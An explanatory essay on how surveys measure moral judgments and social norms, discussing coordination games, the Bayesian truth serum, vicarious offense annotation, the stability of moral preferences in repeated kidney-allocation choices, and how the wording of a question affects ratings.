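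An employee might see nothing wrong with taking office stationery home, think that her colleagues disapprove of it, and know that nearly all of them do it anyway. If a survey asks whether it is acceptable, she could answer "yes" based on her own opinion or her colleagues' behaviour, or "no" because she thinks they disapprove. On Bicchieri's definition, a norm exists when enough people believe that it applies, that most people follow it and that most people think one ought to follow it, so a norm can exist even if hardly anyone personally approves of it.

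In *Fairness Norms and Theory of Mind in an Ultimatum Game* (2014), Castelli, Massaro, Bicchieri and colleagues asked children about both their own opinions and other people's. The 102 children, from a primary school in northern Italy, played a game in which one child proposed how to divide ten tokens, worth sweets or stickers, and a second child accepted or rejected the offer. If the second child rejected it, neither got anything. The proposer could offer five tokens, offer two, or let a coin toss decide between those offers.

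Before each round, the children receiving offers said whether each option was fair and what most of the others in their position thought. Almost all considered both the equal split and the coin toss fair, and they largely agreed about what the majority thought. But they consistently rejected offers of two tokens, even when these came from the coin toss. Their answers about fairness, whether their own views or their guesses about the majority's, would have poorly predicted how they behaved when they lost.

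### Paying people to match each other

*Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (Krupka and Weber, 2013) introduced a way to measure norms by paying people to match others' ratings. Participants read about someone facing a choice and rate each possible action on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". The experimenter then picks one action at random and pays a bonus to everyone who gave it the most common rating in the session.

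Participants could all win the bonus by rating everything "very appropriate", but they couldn't talk to each other to arrange this. They needed a *focal point*, an answer that stands out to everyone. Krupka and Weber expected shared norms to provide one, and they left out a neutral option because it might have become a focal point unrelated to norms.

The payment gives people a reason to set aside their own opinions. Suppose a rater thinks pushing the man off the footbridge is permissible but expects 70% of other people to answer "wrong". If she earns $5 for matching one randomly chosen person, answering "wrong" earns her $3.50 on average and answering "permissible" earns her $1.50. In general, if the bonus is *b* and she expects a share *q* of people to answer "wrong", that answer earns her

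*b*(2*q* − 1)

more than the other. Here that is $2, so she will answer "wrong" unless giving her own opinion is worth more than $2 to her.

A bonus for matching the most common answer gives her an even stronger incentive. If 21 other people each have an independent 70% chance of answering "wrong", there is about a 97% chance that most of them will. Answering "wrong" then earns her about $4.87 on average, and answering "permissible" earns about 13 cents. The instructions tell her to match the others, so she isn't lying if she answers "wrong", but nobody should record her answer as her own opinion.

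Krupka and Weber tested their method on 199 people at three American universities, using two versions of the dictator game. In the standard version, one person has $10 and decides how much to give to another, who has nothing. In the "bully" version, both start with $5 and the first person can give money to the other or take it from them. The same final divisions are possible in both. The table shows some of the average ratings, on a scale from −1 (very inappropriate) to +1 (very appropriate).

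| Final division | Standard version | Rating | Bully version | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 and $0 | Give nothing | −0.80 | Take $5 | −0.90 |
| $8 and $2 | Give $2 | −0.44 | Take $3 | −0.67 |
| $6 and $4 | Give $4 | 0.14 | Take $1 | −0.09 |
| $5 and $5 | Give $5 | 0.87 | Take nothing | 0.93 |
| $0 and $10 | Give $10 | 0.18 | Give $5 | 0.04 |

Participants expected others to judge taking more harshly than giving too little, even when the result was the same. When the result was a $6 and $4 split, 61% rated giving $4 "somewhat appropriate", while the most common rating for taking $1 was "somewhat inappropriate". Participants still disagreed about some actions, even though they were paid to match others' ratings. In the standard version, 43% rated giving away all $10 "very appropriate" and 26% rated it "very inappropriate".

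To see whether the ratings predicted behaviour, Krupka and Weber had other people play the games for money. They assumed that the value of an action *a* to a player is

*u*(*a*) = *V*(π(*a*)) + γ*N*(*a*)

where π(*a*) is the money she receives, *V* is how much she values it, *N*(*a*) is the norm rating and γ is how much she cares about the norm. Pooling their data with results from earlier experiments, they estimated that people would give up about $5 to do something very appropriate rather than very inappropriate. The model predicted many of the differences between versions of the game, though when Krupka and Weber applied estimates from $10 games to $5 games, it predicted too much fairness.

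Participants might have reported what they thought people would do rather than what others would approve of. Krupka and Weber reply that participants would then have had to expect almost everyone to share equally, which is far from how people actually play. This is a good reply, though people can be badly wrong about how others will behave. The instructions raise a bigger problem for moral research because they defined "socially appropriate" as consistent with "moral or proper social behavior", so a participant could rate an act low because it was wicked or because it was rude.

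Two later studies support the idea that the method measures shared norms. *Identifying social norms using coordination games* (Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton, 2015) found similar norms whether the raters were dictators, recipients or uninvolved third parties. If ratings mostly reflected self-interest, dictators should have been more lenient about keeping the money. In *When in Rome* (Krupka, Weber and colleagues, 2022), people born in the United States and abroad rated tipping and lateness while trying to match the ratings of different groups. Krupka and Weber report from an earlier version of this work that foreign-born students gave different ratings when matching Americans than when matching people from their home country. One person can therefore rate the same late arrival in two ways, and each rating could be correct for the group she is trying to match.

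### Agreeing on the words of a rule

People who want to agree may converge on the text of a rule rather than a moral norm. Hannikainen and colleagues (2022), in *Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism*, studied rules whose text and purpose can conflict, such as a ban on late-night music that a woman breaks by singing quietly to herself. As Knobe describes the experiment, participants learned that they could win money by giving the same answer as another person who had received the same case, but they couldn't communicate with that person. This offer made participants more likely to follow the rule's text.

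Hannikainen and colleagues think this happened because people disagree about the moral questions that a rule's purpose raises, while its literal meaning is easy to agree on. If people had already been giving the answer they expected from others when nobody paid them to match, the money should have made little difference, so at least some unpaid answers were probably personal judgments. People may instead have been guessing others' answers carelessly until the money made them take more care. Paying a separate group to explain their own opinions well would help distinguish these explanations.

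AI developers can create a similar incentive without intending to. In *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective*, Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2024) scored raters' quality by how much each rater agreed with the others. They used labels from earlier studies, so the score couldn't have influenced the raters. But if a platform offered more work to people with high scores, annotators would have a reason to give the answers they expected from others. They might also rely on whatever is easiest to agree about, marking every post with a swear word as offensive and overlooking politely worded contempt.

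### When people are wrong about each other

The *false-consensus effect* is a tendency to overestimate how many people share your opinion, which makes second-order beliefs (beliefs about what others think) look more like personal opinions than they should. In *pluralistic ignorance*, most people privately hold one opinion but believe that most others hold the opposite one, so their second-order beliefs differ from their personal opinions.

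Suppose 60 out of 100 people think pushing the man is permissible and 40 think it is wrong. Because of false consensus, the first group might guess that 75 people agree with them, and the second group that 55 do. If a researcher asks what most people think, 60 will answer "permissible" and 40 "wrong", the same split as for their own opinions. She could easily conclude that the two questions measure the same thing.

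With pluralistic ignorance, all 100 people might guess that only 30 find pushing permissible, and so say that most people think it is wrong. If the researcher asks "Is it wrong?" and 30% of each group answer with their guess at what most people think, only 42 people will answer "permissible", although 60 hold that view. The majority opinion will look like a minority one, and anyone who reads the results will have a new reason to believe that most people condemn pushing. Paying people to match each other's answers would make this worse, because all 100 would have a reason to answer "wrong".

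In Wang and colleagues' study, 79% of annotators thought others would be more offended than they were themselves. They could be right, even though the result looks like pluralistic ignorance, because most people can be less offended than average if a minority are much more offended. If 79 people rate an image 1 for offensiveness and 21 rate it 5, the average is 1.84, and the 79 are right to expect a higher average from others. To show that the annotators were wrong, a researcher would have to compare each prediction with the ratings of the people it was about.

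People who hold an opinion can also reasonably give a higher estimate of how common it is than people who disagree with it. If you know little about what others believe, your own reaction is some evidence of how people react. The false consensus effect involves an error only to the extent that people overestimate how many others agree with them.

### The Bayesian truth serum

In 2004, Drazen Prelec proposed using this tendency to reward honest answers. In his *Bayesian truth serum*, each respondent gives her own answer and predicts what share of people will give each answer. If she gives answer *k*, her score is

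log(*x*ₖ / *y*ₖ) + α Σⱼ *x*ⱼ log(*p*ⱼ / *x*ⱼ)

Here *x*ⱼ is the share of people who give answer *j*, *p*ⱼ is the share she predicted, and *y*ₖ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for her answer. The first term rewards her for giving an answer that is more common than people predicted. The second term is zero if her predictions are exactly right and negative otherwise, and α sets its weight.

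Suppose 40% of people answer "permissible" and everyone predicted 25%. Using natural logarithms, those who gave that answer score log(0.40/0.25), or about 0.47, on the first term. The other 60% score log(0.60/0.75), or about −0.22, because their answer was less common than predicted. With α set to 1, everyone also loses about 0.05 for predicting inaccurately. The minority score higher overall, although a payment for matching others' answers would have favoured the majority.

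Honest answers are rewarded because people who hold an opinion tend to give higher estimates of how common it is than people who don't. Suppose respondents start out thinking it equally likely that 20% or 60% of people find pushing permissible. Marta finds it permissible, and she treats her own opinion as evidence for the higher figure. She raises its probability from 50% to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 75%, and therefore expects half of all people to agree with her. Someone who thinks pushing is wrong, reasoning the same way, expects only a third to find it permissible.

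Marta therefore expects "permissible" to be more common than people predict on average. If everyone else is honest, her expected score on the first term is about 0.11 if she answers "permissible" and −0.19 if she answers "wrong". People who think pushing is wrong also have a higher expected score if they answer honestly.

The calculation assumes that respondents start with the same beliefs about the public. Members of a small religious sect may already know that their moral views are unusual, so they learn nothing new about how common a view is from holding it themselves. They may earn more by giving an answer they don't believe. Most respondents also couldn't work out their best answer from the formula, and would have to trust the researcher who says that honest answers earn the most.

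The truth serum's formula uses people's answers and predictions but no correct answer, so two people who disagree about a post can both have a reason to be honest. Pandita and colleagues nevertheless think the serum is less suitable for judging social media posts because, in their view, it requires a single truth on which experts agree. The serum gives Marta a reason to report her own opinion rather than her neighbours', but she could still report either her first recoil or her considered verdict.

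### Answering for another political group

In the truth serum, respondents predict the answers of everyone who takes part. Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues (2023), in *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers*, instead asked annotators to predict how people with a different political identity would react. American online workers who identified as Democrats, Republicans or Independents read YouTube comments on videos from CNN, Fox News and MSNBC. They said whether each comment offended them and whether it would offend members of the other groups. The researchers aimed for 20 annotators per comment, including at least six from each group.

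Democrats and Independents agreed most about what offended them, though only moderately (kappa 0.43). Republicans were the worst at predicting what would offend others. One commenter wrote that Trump and everyone associated with "the insurrection" should be in prison. Most Republicans were offended and expected Independents to be offended too, but most Independents weren't.

Annotators who understand a group can still seem to predict its views wrongly, because the few members whose answers are used to check the prediction may not represent the group well. Suppose 60% of Republicans would find a comment offensive. An annotator who knew this would predict that most Republicans would be offended, but there is a 29% chance that most of a random panel of seven Republicans would not be, which would make the prediction look wrong.

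Pandita and colleagues later used the same annotations to measure how much members of each group agreed with one another. Republicans agreed with each other more when predicting other groups' reactions than when giving their own. Their predictions were also poor, so they may have shared a mistaken picture of their opponents. This is a reason not to treat agreement among predictors as a sign of accuracy. Independents predicted Republicans' reactions better than Democrats did, and Democrats' reactions better than Republicans did.

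It can be hard to predict which group a comment will offend most. One commenter mocked Democrats by claiming that they would soon count abortions as covid deaths. Among the annotators, 66% of Democrats found the comment offensive, compared with 78% of Republicans and all of the Independents. Someone guessing at these ratings would probably have expected Democrats to be the most offended, because the comment insulted them. Each group had too few annotators for these figures to show much about Democrats in general.

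A political group may also be too varied for anyone to speak for it. Pandita and colleagues compared each group's majority verdicts with those of everyone outside the group, using a measure similar to kappa. Democrats as a whole scored 0.321, while Democratic women scored 0.085. Someone asked to predict what "a Democrat" would find offensive might answer differently depending on which Democrats she imagined.

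These difficulties matter because Pandita and colleagues hope vicarious annotation will let developers recruit fewer people from one group by having members of another predict that group's answers. But a developer has to ask both groups first to find out whether the predictions are reliable, and may have to check again when the subject changes from, say, gun control to abortion.

### Whether asking both questions keeps the beliefs apart

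Asking annotators both for their own opinion and for a prediction of what others think makes clear that the two are different, but answering one question may affect the answer to the other. An annotator who has just rated a comment as mildly offensive may start from that rating when predicting what others think, and adjust it too little. Suppose she rated the comment 2 on a seven-point scale and believes others would rate it 6. If her prediction moves a quarter of the way towards her own rating, she will answer 5, and the recorded difference will be 3 points instead of 4.

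Seeing both questions could also make the answers differ more. Cullen's example of the jelly beans and the junk food suggests that people assume a researcher doesn't want the same information twice. An annotator who thinks others would react as she does might therefore look for a reason to give a different number, which would make the recorded difference too large. This could offset the opposite error, which arises when she starts from her own rating to guess what others think, so we can't assume that the difference Wang and colleagues found is an underestimate.

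Pandita and colleagues argue that asking Republicans what Democrats think is a more distanced, and therefore more honest, way to learn how the Republicans themselves see a topic. This conflicts with using the same answers to measure how Democrats react, because a prediction that reflects a Republican's own opinion is a biased measure of Democrats' reactions. If she sets her opinion aside to predict accurately, researchers learn little about what she thinks.

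Asking people about norms may change how they behave. Castelli and colleagues had half of the groups of proposers fill in a questionnaire about what the other children considered fair, partly to draw attention to the norm, and predicted that these proposers would make fairer offers. Similarly, a survey respondent who has just been asked what her neighbours think could give their opinion more weight when she is next asked for her own.

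A researcher can test for this by randomly assigning people to answer one question, the other, or both in either order. If the average ratings are the same whether people answer one question or both, contamination is unlikely to be a serious problem. If they differ and she needs only the averages, she can ask each question to a different group. To find out which individuals disagree with what they take to be the norm, she has to ask the same people both questions, perhaps a week apart so they have time to forget their earlier ratings.

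## The view that moral judgments are formed during the survey

Asking someone the same question a week later makes most sense if she has an opinion to report both times. Psychologists who study *constructed preferences* think that people often have no stored answer and form one when asked. If so, Marta might reach a different verdict on the footbridge case next week.

Slovic introduces the idea in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) with a joke about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says they aren't anything until he calls them. Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler had used the joke to distinguish three views of values. People might have values as they have a body temperature, and report them with some error. They might know their values directly, as they know the multiplication table. Or they might construct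 them while answering. Slovic favors the third view, but claims only that people often construct their preferences.

### Gambles and political opinions

Slovic's main evidence comes from gambles. In an experiment he and Sarah Lichtenstein ran in a Las Vegas casino, one bet offered an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24. The other offered a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5. Both were worth 9 chips on average. Players chose the two bets about equally often, but when they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, about 88% asked more for the one with the big prize. Of the players who had chosen the safer bet, 87% still asked more for the other one.

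Players priced the safer bet higher less often than they chose it. If they had a settled value for each bet and reported it carelessly, the two rates would be expected to be about the same. Slovic's explanation is that a price is an amount of money, so setting one draws attention to the money on offer. In a later experiment, the rate of reversals, in which a player chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the other, fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were things like cinema passes and restaurant dinners instead of money.

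The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to eliminate preference reversals, for instance by paying people to take more care, but failed. Other researchers succeeded in markets where people traded repeatedly, got feedback and lost a lot of money if they were inconsistent. Those traders may have discovered what they had wanted all along, or they may have learned to construct consistent preferences. A moral survey is more like the casino experiment than these markets, because nobody loses money by giving inconsistent answers about trolley problems.

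In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, Zaller and Feldman (1992) proposed a similar account of political opinions. They wanted to explain why people give different answers to the same question at different times, and why trivial changes to a questionnaire affect the results. They think most people have conflicting ideas about most political issues and answer from whichever ideas come to mind first. They reject the assumption that most people have opinions as specific as the typical survey item.

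This view goes further than Knobe's claim that one person can have two intuitions about a case, because it also explains where that person's answer comes from. A respondent can still have values. She can be sure that killing is terrible and that five deaths are worse than one without ever having combined these beliefs into a verdict on the footbridge case.

### What the view predicts about repeated questions

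Suppose that a share *c* of the considerations a respondent might think of favour answer A. When asked, she thinks of three at random and goes with the majority. The probability that she answers A is then

*p* = *c*³ + 3*c*²(1 − *c*)

If she answers the same question in two sessions, and the second answer doesn't depend on the first, the chance that she contradicts herself is

2*p*(1 − *p*)

because she can answer A and then B, or B and then A. If 70% of her considerations favour A, *p* is about 78% and she will contradict herself about a third of the time. If 95% of them favour A, *p* is above 99% and she will contradict herself only 1.4% of the time. So people who construct every answer can still be almost perfectly consistent about easy questions. The view predicts that they will waver on hard ones, and that they will go back and forth rather than switch once and stay there.

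### Ten sessions of kidney decisions

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants answered 60 such questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Every session included the same six comparisons, with the patients' positions and the order of their details shuffled to make the repeats harder to recognise. The researchers analysed responses from 19 people in one study and 52 in another.

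In one of the harder comparisons, patient A would gain 10 years of life, had an elderly dependent, had waited five years for a kidney and was underweight. Patient B would gain 20 years, had no dependents, had waited three years, was obese and would be able to work longer hours. Participants chose A 53% of the time.

The paper's abstract reports that people changed their answers to controversial comparisons around 10–18% of the time on average. This figure is based on stability, which Boerstler and colleagues define as the share of times a person chose the patient she chose more often in a comparison. Someone who picked A eight times out of ten is 80% stable, and her two choices of B count as changes. The paper counts a comparison as controversial if no more than 75% of all choices favoured one patient. In the four comparisons that met this test, changes averaged between 10% and 14% of answers.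 In the easy comparisons, they averaged 1% or less.

A person contradicts herself between two sessions more often than she gives her less common answer. If she gives one answer with probability 0.85 and the other with probability 0.15, the chance that her answers differ between two sessions is 2 × 0.85 × 0.15, or 25.5%.

People differ in how stable their answers are, so a group that averages 85% stability will usually contradict itself less often than a group in which everyone is 85% stable. If 70% of a group always give the same answer and the other 30% toss a coin each time, the average is still 85%, but only 15% of the group will give different answers in two sessions. Boerstler and colleagues found that some participants were perfectly stable on the controversial comparisons while others were close to 50%. Given the spread they report, about 20% of participants would contradict themselves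 between two showings of the least stable comparison, if their answers were independent.

The difference between the two measures matters when comparing studies. Boerstler and colleagues cite a study by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong on dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others, in which 8–20% of participants switched between saying that someone should make the sacrifice and saying that they should not. This is the share of people who contradicted themselves, so we should compare it with the 20% rather than the 10–14%.

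The stability score also makes people with no preference look more consistent than they are. The lowest possible score is 50%, but random answers usually score higher. Each comparison in the larger study could appear 20 times, and if someone answered by tossing a coin each time, her more common answer would make up 59% of the total on average.

### Slow answers and close calls

The evidence is mostly against careless clicking as an explanation for these results. In the larger study, participants had to confirm each choice in a window, and they took back their choice in fewer than 2% of the repeated comparisons. Excluding the quickest answers didn't make participants look significantly more stable either.

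In an exploratory analysis, Boerstler and colleagues found that people took longer when they departed from their usual answer. For the comparison described above, they averaged 13.7 seconds when giving their less common answer and 9.1 seconds when giving their usual one. The medians were closer, at eight and six seconds.

Difficulty was more clearly related to instability. The researchers estimated how much weight each participant gave to each detail, such as years of life gained, and used these weights to calculate a priority score for each patient. The difference between the two patients' scores shows how close the decision was for that participant. On the controversial comparisons, participants' choices were more stable when the difference was larger, with a correlation of 0.43.

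This result fits the prediction that people waver when their considerations are evenly balanced. But someone who gives each consideration a fixed weight and makes small random errors would also waver most on close questions, because a small error is enough to change the answer. The result counts against the idea that answers to all questions are equally unstable, but it doesn't show that people lacked a prior view.

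Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers in each session, then checked how often the models' predictions matched for new pairs of patients. Predictions matched about 80% of the time for models of the same person and about 74% of the time for models of different people. Sixty answers aren't enough to determine a rule exactly, so the researchers also fitted models to the answers of an imaginary participant who always followed the same rule. The predictions of those models matched only 88% of the time.

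They take the gap between 80% and 88% as evidence that people changed how they decided from session to session. The gap doesn't establish this, because the imaginary participant never made a mistake. A person who always used one rule but made some random errors would also produce models that agreed less than the imaginary participant's. A fairer comparison would use an imaginary participant who made as many random errors as a real one.

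### Simpler rules or random variation

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues ran a larger version of the experiment in *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025, presented at AAAI 2026). They analysed data from 404 people who had completed at least three of five sessions. About a thousand others had dropped out early or failed attention checks, so those who remained may have been more careful than average.

Each patient's description now had eight details. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, and they varied in how many details favoured each patient. Depending on the comparison, minority answers averaged between 6% and 20%, and they were more common when some details favoured one patient and some favoured the other. These percentages understate how inconsistent the answers were, because someone who completed three sessions saw each comparison only six times. Even if she tossed a coin every time,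 only about 34% of her answers would be minority answers on average.

The models fitted to each person also varied. Two models of the same person tended to agree less when more time had passed between the sessions, but the correlation was weak, at −0.12. Keswani and colleagues then divided people at the median on two measures, how stable their answers were and how stable their models were.

| Answers to repeated comparisons | Fitted models | People | What happened over the sessions |
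|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Came to rely on fewer details |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Came to rely on fewer details |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Kept using many details in much the same way |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Kept using many details, with shifting weights |

To measure how many details a person relied on, the researchers calculated the *entropy* of her model. If *w*ₖ is the share of total importance that the model gives to detail *k*, the entropy is

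−Σₖ *w*ₖ ln *w*ₖ

Entropy is 0 for a person who considers only the waiting list and about 2.08 for one who gives all eight details equal importance. It fell across sessions in both groups with stable answers, which suggests that people in those groups were simplifying their rules. It stayed high in the other two groups, and Keswani and colleagues suggest that the largest group may have been answering more randomly.

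However, the measures don't distinguish complex thinking from random answering very well. If someone answers at random, a model fitted to her 60 answers will pick up accidental patterns in several details. She will appear to use many details and to change their weights every session, just as the group of 153 did. The researchers also report that this group's total shift in weights grew strongly over the sessions, but they calculated it as a running total of squared changes, which can't go down. The finding that this group shifted more than the others is more informative.

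Better evidence of real change comes from testing a model on later answers. If a person's weights are fixed and her errors are equally common throughout, a model trained on one session should predict her answers in the last session as well as in the next one. For the group of 153, predictions got worse in three of four tests as more questions went by. Their preferences may have drifted, but they may also have got bored and made more errors towards the end.

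Even the simplified rules are open to two interpretations. People may have worked out what mattered to them and stopped paying attention to the rest, or they may have grown tired of reading about obesity and working hours so many times. Keswani and colleagues accept that we can't tell which from choices alone. A developer modeling someone's moral views should trust the later answers if the person was learning and the earlier ones if she was tired.

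### Revising an opinion aloud

One way to find out is to ask people what they are thinking. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 Americans about kidney allocation for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* Participants said which details should count, then explained their choices in three comparisons, two of which came from the earlier repeat-session study.

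Four of the 20 respondents changed an opinion they had already expressed. Two did so when the interviewer asked why a patient's dependents should matter. Another had dismissed working hours as irrelevant, but hesitated over a comparison because the hours seemed to indicate how well a patient would live after the transplant, "even though I said that shouldn't matter". Six said they were unsure of their judgments, and some wanted more information about the patients. Respondents who have to imagine the missing facts may imagine different ones next time and change their answers.

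The interviews also show people forming a judgment from separate considerations. One participant compared life expectancy, then decided that a two-year difference in waiting time was too small to count. Another gave each patient points. Many felt that they were weighing the details, but when the interviewers asked for the weights, they could say only which details mattered more. We would expect this if people have general priorities and work out how to apply them to each pair of patients.

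However, asking for reasons may cause some of the revisions, as with think-aloud protocols. The interviews are therefore good evidence that people can form or revise a judgment while giving it, but weaker evidence of how often they do so in an ordinary survey.

### Questions that adapt to earlier answers

Some researchers use each answer to choose the next question, a method called *active learning*. If a participant has favoured the patient who would live longer, the program might next offer a pair in which the patient with the shorter life expectancy has waited much longer for a kidney. It tries to choose the question that would reveal most about how much weight she gives each factor, so that it can ask fewer questions.

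*On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) argues that active learning, in which a program uses a person's earlier answers to choose her next questions, relies on her preferences being stable. If she changes her mind halfway through, the program keeps choosing questions based on her old preferences. Boerstler and colleagues point out that close calls reveal the most about how someone decides, but are also where people contradict themselves most.

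The argument for caution rests on simulations that changed artificial respondents' preferences after 10, 20 or 30 questions and compared adaptive questions with random ones. When patients were described by five details, the better of two adaptive methods recovered and overtook random questioning within about 20 questions. With ten details and a later change, adaptive questioning often did no better than random, and sometimes did worse.

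The better adaptive method's advantage also depended on the source of the instability. It remained when simulated respondents had fixed weights and made random errors only after comparing the patients. When the weights varied from one question to the next, the advantage disappeared unless the variation was small. Because no real people took part, the simulations can't show which kind of instability is more common.

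### Three readings of a changed answer

Most answers in these studies did not change. In Boerstler and colleagues' work, people chose their usual patient nearly always on the easy comparisons and more than 85% of the time on the controversial ones. In the comparison that split participants 53 to 47, average stability was 86%, so most of the disagreement was between people rather than from individuals changing their answers. Boerstler and colleagues accept asking once where 80–90% stability is enough, but they want repeated questions for decisions as serious as who gets a kidney.

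When a person's answer changes, the change may come from noise in reporting a fixed view, a real change of mind, or the lack of any prior view. The stability score can't distinguish these, because it ignores the order of the answers. Suppose two people each choose patient A in six of ten sessions, one answering AAAAAABBBB and the other ABAABBABAA. Both are 60% stable, but the first has probably changed her mind, because her answers switch only once, whereas six As and four Bs in random order would switch about five times on average.

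The second person is harder to interpret. She may have a firm view and sometimes misread the details. She may think the two patients have equal claims, which is also a settled view, and pick one because the survey requires it. Or she may be working out an answer from scratch each time. An option saying that the patients' claims are equal would help identify whether she holds that view.

To distinguish random error from judgments formed during the survey, a researcher could ask for the same judgment in two ways, as the casino experiment did. Participants might choose between two patients in one session and rate each patient's claim in another. If they have a fixed view and make random errors, the two formats should favour the same patient overall. If most participants choose patient A but give patient B the higher rating, random error is an unlikely explanation, and they are probably forming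 their judgments partly in response to the format.

Stable answers don't prove that someone had a view before the survey. A respondent may form a judgment in the first of ten sessions and repeat it in the other nine because she remembers it or the rule she used. If many people form their views this way, they should change their answers more often between the first two sessions than between the last two.

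## Changing the moral word in the question

Replacing one moral word with another is a smaller change than switching formats. Psychologists have done this unintentionally by comparing results from studies that ask whether an act is wrong with results from studies that ask whether it is forbidden, inappropriate or blameworthy.

If Marta has a single reaction to pushing the man and uses all these words to report it, near-synonyms should give nearly the same results. A strong word like "forbidden" might lower every rating a little, because people need a stronger reaction before they agree that an act is forbidden. But if people answer the question as worded, the gap between the ratings for two words should vary from act to act. Messy eating, for example, might be inappropriate without being blameworthy, while theft is both.

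These predictions matter differently to researchers. Suppose people's average reactions to two vignettes are *J*₁ and *J*₂, and a new word shifts the ratings by δ₁ and δ₂. The recorded difference is then

(*J*₁ − *J*₂) + (δ₁ − δ₂)

If the word shifts both ratings equally, the last term is zero, and a researcher who only wants to know which act people condemn more can ignore the word's effect. Otherwise, part of the difference between the ratings comes from the word.

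### Four adjectives

In *Wording effects in moral judgments*, O'Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong (2010) showed 740 American online workers 15 vignettes, including trolley cases, incest and lying. Participants rated statements such as "turning the train was wrong" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 9 (strongly agree). The researchers randomly assigned each person one of four adjectives, with or without "morally" in front of it, and kept that wording the same for every vignette.

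The average rating was 5.81 for "wrong", 5.80 for "inappropriate", 5.59 for "forbidden" and 5.45 for "blameworthy". The choice of adjective accounted for about 2% of the variation in ratings (generalized eta-squared = 0.019), and adding "morally" accounted for less than 1%. O'Hara and his co-authors concluded that researchers can legitimately compare studies that use different words.

The gaps were wider for some acts. People rated disgusting eating habits about 4.0 for "wrong" and 3.4 for "blameworthy". Adding "morally" lowered the ratings of these habits from 4.09 to 3.37. We would expect this if people answer the question as worded, since bad table manners can be inappropriate without being morally inappropriate.

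The adjective made no significant difference for some other acts, such as deceit. But a significant effect for disgust and a non-significant one for deceit don't show that the two effects differ. A direct test across all 15 vignettes found no significant evidence that the adjective's effect depended on the vignette, so the same shift in every vignette could explain the results for the four adjectives. The effect of "morally" did vary significantly between vignettes.

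O'Hara and colleagues also found it reassuring that, where wording mattered, the averages for each type of act stayed on the same side of the scale's midpoint. This wasn't true of every vignette. Without "morally", the cannibalism vignette averaged 5.79 and 5.09 for "wrong" in the two orders of presentation, but 4.71 and 4.24 for "blameworthy", so people leaned towards calling the act wrong but away from calling it blameworthy. Each average comes from fewer than 50 people, and this is one comparison among dozens, so chance could explain the difference. Even so, a small effect across 15 vignettes doesn't guarantee that the majority view of any one of them will stay the same when the wording changes.

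### Permissible acts and acts people should do

Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal (2017), in *It's not right but it's permitted*, concluded that moral terms are not interchangeable. They gave 660 online workers dilemmas in which someone could commit a smaller wrong to prevent a greater harm. Each participant read three versions of one dilemma. In one, the act was legal, in another, it carried a four-year prison sentence, and the third didn't mention the law. Participants rated whether the act was wrong, blameworthy, impermissible or unacceptable, whether the person should do it, and whether it was the best action.

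Ratings were harsher for "should" and "best action" than for the other four terms. Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal suggest that these terms draw attention to the calculation behind the sacrifice, and that people condemn the sacrifice to avoid looking cold. A simpler explanation is that the questions mean different things. Someone who thinks the act is permissible but not a duty will look lenient on one scale and harsh on the other, even if she doesn't worry about her reputation.

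Ratings also depended on whether the act was legal. On a seven-point scale, condemnation averaged 4.37 when the act was illegal, 3.90 when the vignette didn't mention the law and 3.35 when the act was legal. Legality had about twice as large an effect on "impermissible" (eta-squared 0.031) as on the other terms (0.015 to 0.018), which suggests that some people took the word to be partly about the law. But legality also affected "wrong", and the difference in effect between terms was not significant when the researchers analysed the results by dilemma instead of by participant.

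The two studies' conclusions differ partly because they tested different words. O'Hara's four adjectives are all used to condemn an act, while the clearest difference in the later study involved "should" and "best action", which are used to recommend one. Participants in the later study also saw all the terms together, which probably led them to look for differences in meaning. O'Hara's participants didn't know there were other terms, so someone who saw only "blameworthy" may have used it as a general word for bad behaviour. Finally, O'Hara and his co-authors call small effects negligible, while Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal think they may still matter for theories of moral judgment.

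### Wrongness and blame

Questions that use different moral words can get similar average answers even if people base those answers on different facts. Cushman (2008) tested this in *Crime and punishment* with stories such as one in which Jenny welds metal in a sculpture class while her partner holds it. He varied whether Jenny wants to burn her partner's hand, whether she thinks the heat will travel down the metal and burn it, and whether the hand is burned or the partner happens to let go. Each of the eight stories had eight versions. Participants saw only one version of each story, and 160 people answered each question.

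The table shows how much of the variation in ratings each fact explained.

| Question | What the agent believed | What the agent wanted | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong was the behaviour? | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Was it permissible or forbidden? | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| How much blame does the agent deserve? | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| How much should the agent be punished? | 38% | 30% | 20% |

Suppose Jenny wants and expects to burn her partner's hand, but the partner lets go and isn't burned. People judge her behaviour to be nearly as wrong as if the hand had been burned, but they blame her noticeably less. If Jenny neither wants nor expects any harm but the hand is burned anyway, the burn raises people's judgments of blame more than their judgments of wrongness.

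The percentages understate how much outcomes mattered. Each fact had two versions that appeared equally often, so the change it made to the average rating is proportional to the square root of its share of the variation. The outcome therefore changed wrongness ratings about 22% as much as the agent's belief did (√(3/62)), and blame ratings about 66% as much (√(22/50)). If "blame" were just a milder way of saying "wrong", these two figures should be similar.

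People also use "blame" without any moral meaning, as when they blame the rain for a cancelled picnic. Cushman replies that "punish" has no such meaning, and outcomes affected answers about punishment almost as much as answers about blame. Kupfer (2026), in *Mental states*, adds that people may infer a person's state of mind from the outcome. A burned hand might make some readers suspect that Jenny knew what would happen, whatever the story says.

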